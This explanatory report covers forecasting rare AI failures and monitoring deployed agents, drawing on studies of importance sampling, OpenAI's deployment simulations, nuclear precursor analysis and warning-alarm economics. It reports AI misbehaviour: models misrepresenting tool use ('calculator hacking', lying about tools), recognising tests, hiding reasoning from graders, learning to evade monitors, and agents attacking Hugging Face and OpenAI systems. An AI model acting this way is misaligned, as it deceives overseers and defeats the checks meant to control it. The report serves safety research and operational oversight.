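The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a test may be too small to include the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line describes only ordinary queries. A million real queries would include about 100 that use the trick, and about 50 would succeed.

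In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability, on any prompt, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

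This is much worse than the 34% of underestimates in the original study. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from a single instruction, so those queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten highest scores, which vary by chance from one test to another. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise remains even if the straight line is exactly right. The usual way of fitting the line to ten points makes the forecast slightly too high on average, which helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. An operator can't rely on that bias as a safety margin, because leaving a kind of query out of the test can easily lower the forecast by more than the bias raises it.

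Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, their training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But a model can become more predictable without becoming safer. When they removed the parts of the training meant to prevent this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They also tested the method on an agent that moves through a grid with traps, which is a much simpler case than an agent with access to a company's servers, and the error fell 14-fold.

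### Making rare failures common enough to count

Engineers who simulate driverless cars have a similar problem, because a realistic simulation contains very few crashes. They can use *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous situations more common than in real traffic and gives each resulting crash less weight. If simulated drivers cut in sharply 100 times as often as real ones, a crash that starts this way counts as a hundredth of a crash. O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) used this method to estimate crash probabilities on a simulated motorway 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random simulation. Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations and reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

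*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, was a forerunner of the work by Jones and colleagues. One of its approaches uses importance sampling to search for inputs that make a model produce a particular word. If the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero, even though such inputs may exist. Another approach fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a word, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the word. This can give a positive estimate without an example, but its accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits.

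In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared such methods on small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, while Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased. But Wu and Hilton's method could perform better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more than overestimates. The best method therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer an estimate that is too high, even if it leads to more false alarms.

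In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of a single query. They alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version would be harmful, and each would count as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Together they would count as 0.05 harmful answers in 500, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000. In 500 attempts, the original model would most likely have given no harmful answers.

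In experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. The results also show that a single attempt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it tried each query 10,000 times.

Small changes of wording mattered even more. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one of 25 rewordings. So a precise estimate for one wording can be a very poor guide to what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the riskiest unseen queries accurately, but the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set, and both sets came from rewordings of the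 same 309 questions.

Another technique, *multilevel splitting*, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts lead to long answers, 10% of those lead to even longer ones, and so on for six stages, the final probability is one in a million, but the tester never has to estimate a probability below 10%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a version of this to study excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. They needed only the models' answers, whereas Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' internals. But their prompts were artificial strings of tokens chosen using a second model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

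Driverless cars are in some ways easier to test this way. Recordings of traffic show how often real drivers cut in, so engineers know how much weight to give each simulated crash, and collisions are easy to recognise. Testers of language models need comparable data on what users ask, and a judge, often another model, to decide which answers are harmful. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing severe failures can also be dangerous. An AI agent that escapes its test environment can do real damage.

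In both fields, a simulation can miss situations that its designers left out. Cruise could have simulated millions of crashes without learning what its car would do with a pedestrian underneath it, unless some of the simulations included that situation.

### Forecasts checked after release

Real conversations can provide the missing data on what users ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses recent ChatGPT conversations to test a model before release. The team cuts off each conversation after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. Automated graders check these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of answers containing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations with it, so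 the team can compare the forecast rates with the actual ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts for several GPT-5-series models were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, all too low. The table shows those five and two of the more accurate forecasts.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed after release |
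|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

"Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast implied that it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

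Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were closer to the actual rate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the second comparison favours the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

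The simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, it predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, while OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts predicted seven. The team set its final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and it made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

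The behaviours in this check occurred between 2 and 322 times per 100,000 answers, so they were far more common than rare serious failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling. None of the studies that forecast rarer failures compares its forecasts with rates observed after a model's release.

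Outside researchers usually can't repeat OpenAI's test because companies generally can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. Williams and colleagues tried the public WildChat dataset as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

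### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files, run commands and contact other services. Reconstructing everything an agent had access to may be impossible, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues use a second model to simulate the result of each action. In a test based on 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding agents, they gave this model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. They then used a third model to distinguish simulated runs from real ones. It misidentified the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the rate was 11.6%.

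When the team replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real records. The team also forecast rates for the model's successor, GPT-5.5, but published no comparison with what happened after its release. The first result suggests that the replays are realistic, but the method's forecasts for agents have not yet been shown to be accurate.

Even realistic replays of employees' coding work would probably not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a hacking test. Replaying each record separately also leaves out how agents influence one another.

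### Failures beyond the reach of these forecasts

All of these methods require someone to define the failure. OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy before its GPT-4o update, so even perfect forecasts of everything it did measure would have missed that failure. Williams and colleagues partly address this by having a model search the simulated answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it, but that behaviour was fairly common. The corresponding search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 answers could rule out only new behaviours that occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers, assuming it caught every new behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

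In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some unknown failures inevitably appear only after release, and proposes looking for them in users' reactions. This can expose failures sooner, but only after some users have encountered them.

Forecasts also become less reliable when people start using a model differently. Old conversations show what users asked the previous model to do, but a more capable one may attract new requests or gain new tools. People who want to misuse a model will change their approach when it refuses. Jones and colleagues didn't test their method under such changes.

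Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Extrapolating from its test results would then forecast its behaviour in a much larger test rather than in deployment. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. This is good evidence that replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise. However, similar averages don't rule out rare situations in which a model notices the difference and behaves differently. The graders also often depend on the model's written reasoning to detect deliberate deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

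## Which signals should an operator watch, and when should one stop the system?

Tests before release can't reveal every failure, so an operator also needs signals to watch while the system runs and a rule for when to stop it. Refineries, nuclear plants and software companies have used such warning schemes for years.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who must act | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
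| Tiered indicators in refining | Leaks, demands on safety systems, overdue safety work | The company | Serious leaks have become rarer, but the cause is unclear |
| Nuclear precursor analysis | The probability that an event or fault would have led to core damage | The regulator's analysts, then the plant | It finds hidden faults, but its effect on accidents is unmeasured |
| Error budget | Failed requests against a fixed allowance | The development team, which stops releasing changes | Mostly companies' own accounts |
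| Staged release | Failures among the first users of a new version | Engineers, who withdraw the version | It catches frequent faults and misses rare ones |
| Fault injection | Whether safeguards respond to a deliberate fault | Whoever owns the safeguard | It shows weaknesses directly, but only against the faults someone chose |

### Leaks and failed safeguards at refineries

After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board asked for indicators that tracked dangerous equipment instead of workers' injuries. According to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), BP had already collected some suitable information but had not used it systematically.

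The resulting standard, RP 754, dates from 2010, and its fourth edition came out in August 2026, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *API Publishes Fourth Edition of Process Safety Performance Indicators Standard* (2026). The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers major incidents such as large leaks, and Tier 2 covers less severe ones. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that had to open. Tier 4 measures operating discipline. Keim, who testified to the board for the institute, gave emergency drills and overdue inspections of safety-critical equipment as examples of Tier 4 indicators.

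In an article for chemical engineers, AIChE (2016) suggests that more frequent minor events might mean a serious one is "imminent". As in mines, this is plausible only where the minor and serious events share a cause, so a company should count corroded pipes and faulty valves separately.

AFPM, a trade association for refiners, publishes the Tier 1 counts. At refineries, the count fell from 225 in 2011 to 92 in 2022, and the rate per hour worked fell by 56%. At petrochemical plants, the count rose from 68 to 72, but hours worked rose by 84%, so the rate fell by 43%. We can't conclude from these figures that the indicators caused the improvement, because there is no comparison group, the set of reporting sites changed, and refineries had made all of their progress by 2016. AFPM also warns against reading anything into year-to-year changes.

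The scheme also lets each company decide how to respond. The institute considers the first two tiers suitable for public reporting and intends the other two for internal use, so outsiders see mostly lagging indicators.

### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Through its precursor programme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close each near miss came to disaster. It set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

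The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the calculation. When an event such as a loss of outside power disrupts a reactor, analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the probability that the event would have led to core damage, given whatever else was out of order. When a safeguard was broken but no such event occurred, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it raised it by at least one in 1,000.

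For events, the threshold can be higher, so that routine shutdowns don't overwhelm the analysts. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana. The analysts estimated the probability of core damage at six in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so they did not classify the fire as a precursor.

Nuclear plants must by law report specified events and faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers the 165 reports from that year. A first screening removed 141, and analysts found nine accident precursors among the other 24. An inspection found a tenth, which the plant had not reported. Eight of the ten were faults that had disabled a safeguard for between three months and a year. Six of those eight involved emergency generators, which normally stand idle, so a plant can keep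 producing power while its backup is broken.

The number of precursors alone is a poor measure of safety. From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74, its lowest total for any ten years, and the NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight works. But two of the 74 carried about 65% of the total risk. One more event of that size would have raised the total risk by about a third while adding only one to the count.

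An operator of AI agents could use the same approach. Suppose agents attempt 200 unauthorised deletions a year and a permission check stops all of them. If tests show that the check misses one attempt in 1,000, the operator should expect 0.2 deletions a year, or one every five years, even though none has happened. This estimate is only as accurate as the measured miss rate. If the check always misses one unusual form of the command, rather than missing attempts at random, the real risk depends on how often agents use that form.

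### A plant that should have stopped earlier

The programme takes time to produce results, so it is better suited to learning than to deciding when to stop a plant in danger. The last significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list shows how hard that decision can be. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the six-inch-thick lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it was bulging. The NRC later estimated that this damage, along with other faults at the plant, had raised the probability of core damage by six in 1,000.

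GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with them, but didn't recognise the danger or fully report what they had seen. The NRC also rated the plant's owner a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably growing, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made the failure harder to find.

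By late 2001 the NRC knew of cracked tubes at a similar plant and wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of the year. The owner asked to wait for a refuelling stop in March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a shutdown in mid-February. It had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance for licence changes. According to GAO, the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. GAO recommended that the NRC develop specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

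A nuclear plant's licence specifies how long the plant may run with a given safeguard out of order before it has to begin shutting down. When an emergency cooling system at the Hatch plant in Georgia failed in December 2023, the limit was 14 days, and staff restored the system in about four hours. Because the plant and its regulator agreed on the limit beforehand, nobody has to estimate the chance of an accident while under pressure to keep running. An operator of AI agents could similarly decide in advance that they may work for at most an hour while their monitoring is down.

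### Error budgets, staged releases and planted faults

Software teams often agree in advance on how much failure they will accept. A service that promises 99.9% success on 10 million requests a month has an *error budget* of 10,000 failures. Under Google's example policy, a team that exceeds its budget over four weeks stops releasing changes, apart from urgent fixes, until the service meets its target again. But a deleted database and a page that fails to load each count as one failure, so an operator of agents also needs a separate and much smaller budget for precursors of serious harm.

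A *staged release* gives a new version to a few users before everyone else. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes were immediate, so a trial on a few thousand computers would almost certainly have prevented most of them. Rare faults can still pass such a trial. If a service handles 10 million tasks a day and the new version gets 1% of them, a first day without serious failures covers 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, or 300 serious failures a day after full release.

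*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. Netflix used a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, which forced its engineers to build services that could keep running when a server failed. The same approach can test whether people and monitors notice a danger. ABC News reported in 2015 that US government testers carried mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials could not have learned this from a record of the weapons that screeners confiscated.

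About 60 planted faults are enough for a useful test of an AI monitor. If the monitor catches all 60, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of similar faults. The test doesn't measure how well the monitor catches kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

### Telling a real increase from chance

An operator who counts a precursor every week has to decide when a rise is more than chance. The British statistician E. S. Page published a simple method in 1954, called *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum". Each week, the operator adds the new count *x* to a running total, subtracts an allowance *k*, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

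*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *x* − *k*).

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a chosen limit *h*. Small excesses add up in *S* if they continue, while the effect of a single high week soon fades.

Suppose a permission check normally blocks four dangerous actions a week, and the operator wants to know quickly if the average doubles to eight. The allowance *k* should lie between these averages, so let *k* = 6, and let *h* = 6 as well.

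| Week | Blocked actions | Count minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

If blocked actions occur independently at the normal rate, this rule gives a false alarm about once in seven years. If the rate doubles, the rule takes an average of 3.6 weeks to raise an alarm. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm after any week with 11 or more blocked actions, gives about as many false alarms but takes 5.4 weeks to detect the doubling.

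Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for AI systems but warn that successive observations from a live system are often dependent. An agent that tries the same blocked command nine times could set off the alarm by itself, so the operator should count those attempts as one event. If traffic is growing, the operator should track blocked actions per 10,000 tasks instead of the raw count. The rule may also need a new average after the model or tools change.

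CUSUM is useful for precursors that occur several times a month. It can't help with serious failures themselves, which are too rare to track with weekly counts, or with a fault that does all its damage on the first day.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a warning catches 80% of serious failures and also sounds in 5% of safe months. This would be a very good warning by the standards of the methods described so far. If one month in 100 contains a failure, 1,000 months look like this:

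| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with a failure | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe months | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All months | 57.5 | 942.5 | 1,000 |

Of the 57.5 alarms, eight are correct, or about 14%. The operator would hear an alarm about every 17 months and a correct one about every ten years, so most staff would probably leave before hearing a correct one.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a failure from 1% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.2%. But as the system gets safer, a smaller share of alarms is correct. If one month in 1,000 contains a failure, only 1.6% of alarms are correct.

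A second check can help. If an investigation has the same error rates as the alarm and its errors are independent, a failure follows 72% of the alarms it confirms. However, the alarm and investigation together catch only 64% of failures. An investigator who relies on the same logs that trigger the alarm will also tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a pause is worth its cost

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth obeying. Let *p* be the probability of a failure, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of pausing. If a pause would avert the failure, it saves *pL* on average, so the operator should pause when

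*p* > *C*/*L*.

At a probability of 14%, pausing is worthwhile if the potential loss is more than about seven times the cost of the pause. For a pause that costs $100,000, the threshold is a loss of about $720,000.

In a month without an alarm, the probability of a failure is 0.2%, and a pause is worthwhile only if the loss from a failure is more than about 470 times the loss from pausing. The alarm therefore affects the decision only when the ratio of these losses is between seven and 470. If the ratio is below seven, the operator should keep the system running even when the alarm sounds. If it is above 470, the risk is too high even in a month without an alarm, and the operator should redesign the system or keep it off.

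A pause averts a failure only if someone uses it to find and fix the problem. If that works half the time, a pause is worthwhile only when the loss from the failure would be more than 14 times the cost of the pause. Partial measures are often a better choice. If withdrawing the agents' permission to delete files would prevent the same failure at a tenth of the cost of a full pause, the loss needed to justify it is also a tenth as large.

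These calculations assume that an alarm reaches someone who can act on it. The next table shows what happens over 1,000 months when it doesn't, with losses expressed as the equivalent number of pauses. In the third row, half of all alarms never arrive. In the fourth, staff tired of false alarms ignore 80% of all alarms at random. In the last, reviewers dismiss 80% of false alarms but also 25% of correct ones.

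| What happens to alarms | Pauses | Failures not averted | Total cost if a failure costs 10 pauses | Total cost if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning scheme | 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Every alarm leads to a pause | 58 | 2 | 78 | 158 |
| Half never reach a decision-maker | 29 | 6 | 89 | 329 |
| Staff ignore four in five | 12 | 8.4 | 96 | 432 |
| Reviewers dismiss most false alarms | 16 | 4 | 56 | 216 |

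Lost and ignored alarms remove most of the scheme's value, even though the warning is as accurate as before. Skilled reviewers help if a failure is as bad as ten pauses, because they avoid many needless pauses. If a failure is as bad as 50 pauses, they leave the operator worse off than pausing at every alarm would, because the two extra failures they let through outweigh the pauses they save. The two approaches do equally well when a failure is as bad as about 21 pauses.

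Organisations whose systems could fail very seriously should therefore give reviewers less freedom to dismiss alarms. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced an alert to its agents and advised that the run did not have to stop. A rule requiring a pause until someone could explain the agents' behaviour would have removed that choice, but it would also have interrupted an unknown number of harmless runs.

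### When an indicator becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company, paid its contractor the Shaw Group bonuses for low injury rates at three nuclear plants. Between 2004 and 2006, a Shaw safety manager named Walter Cardin left out or misclassified more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses and later paid $6.2 million to settle the case. A jury convicted Cardin of fraud in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

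An AI operator's metrics can also improve without anyone lying, while the danger stays the same or grows. A team that has to reduce its alerts can raise its classifier's threshold or close doubtful cases as harmless. If developers train a model on its monitor's verdicts, the model can learn to avoid whatever the monitor looks for.

Operators can reduce the temptation by basing rewards on the share of planted faults a team catches, or on how quickly it resolves precursors, instead of on a low count. Teams can game these measures too. A team that plants its own faults will be tempted to choose easy ones, so someone outside the team should plant them.

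### What the rules for AI require in late 2026

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents with AI systems.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" with the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
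| US federal order on driverless cars | In force | Crashes | Five days for the more serious ones |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law passed, takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents with the most powerful models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law passed, duties don't apply yet | Serious incidents | 15 days, less for deaths and some other harms |

Most of these duties begin only after harm has occurred. Of the four kinds of critical incident listed in SB 53, three involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It doesn't count if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the fourth kind, if at all. By contrast, US mines and nuclear plants must report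 many events that hurt no one.

Incident reports also usually omit how much the system was used. The federal order on driverless cars requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so the public can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer their mileage. Pan and colleagues propose reporting standards that would pair each incident with usage figures, but no government has adopted such standards for AI agents.

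No rule in the table specifies a number of incidents or alerts at which a developer must pause. Regulators can intervene afterwards, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits after the 2023 crash. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they breach it. A pause rule in the framework therefore has some legal force, but the developer may change the rule if it publishes the change and its reasons.

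Other pause commitments are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Those thresholds concern what a model could do, and a company can stay below them while precursors of a serious failure accumulate. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised more monitoring of its agents' reasoning, regular automated security tests and a centralised process for responding to incidents. It said it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and evaluations, where the attack began.

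### Measures that reveal hidden fragility

The law leaves these choices largely to operators, so they need to choose their own measures and agree in advance how to respond to each. The limits in this table are examples, and each operator would have to set its own based on the cost of a pause and the likely loss.

| Measure | What an operator of AI agents could record | Example of an agreed response |
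|---|---|---|
| Remaining margin | Cases awaiting human review each day, as a share of what reviewers can handle | Give agents no new work above 90% |
| Exposure | Tasks completed, separately for each use and set of permissions | Start a new record when an agent moves to a more demanding use |
| Recovery time | Time from an alert until every agent has stopped and its credentials no longer work, measured in drills | Reduce the number of agents if a drill takes more than 30 minutes |
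| Unresolved precursors | The age of each open precursor and the estimated chance that it leads to a serious failure | Withdraw the permission involved if nobody has fixed it within a week |
| Detection | Share of planted faults that monitors and reviewers catch | Suspend unsupervised work below 80% |

All five signals can worsen while the number of serious failures stays at zero. Reviewers working at 98% of capacity may still clear every case, and an agent with overly broad permissions may go months without misusing them. Recovery time matters because agents act quickly. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the agents that were attacking its systems. A drill could have revealed that delay before the incident.

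An operator who can start with only one of these should test detection. A monitor that catches few planted faults will also catch few precursors, so poor detection will make the service look safer than it is.
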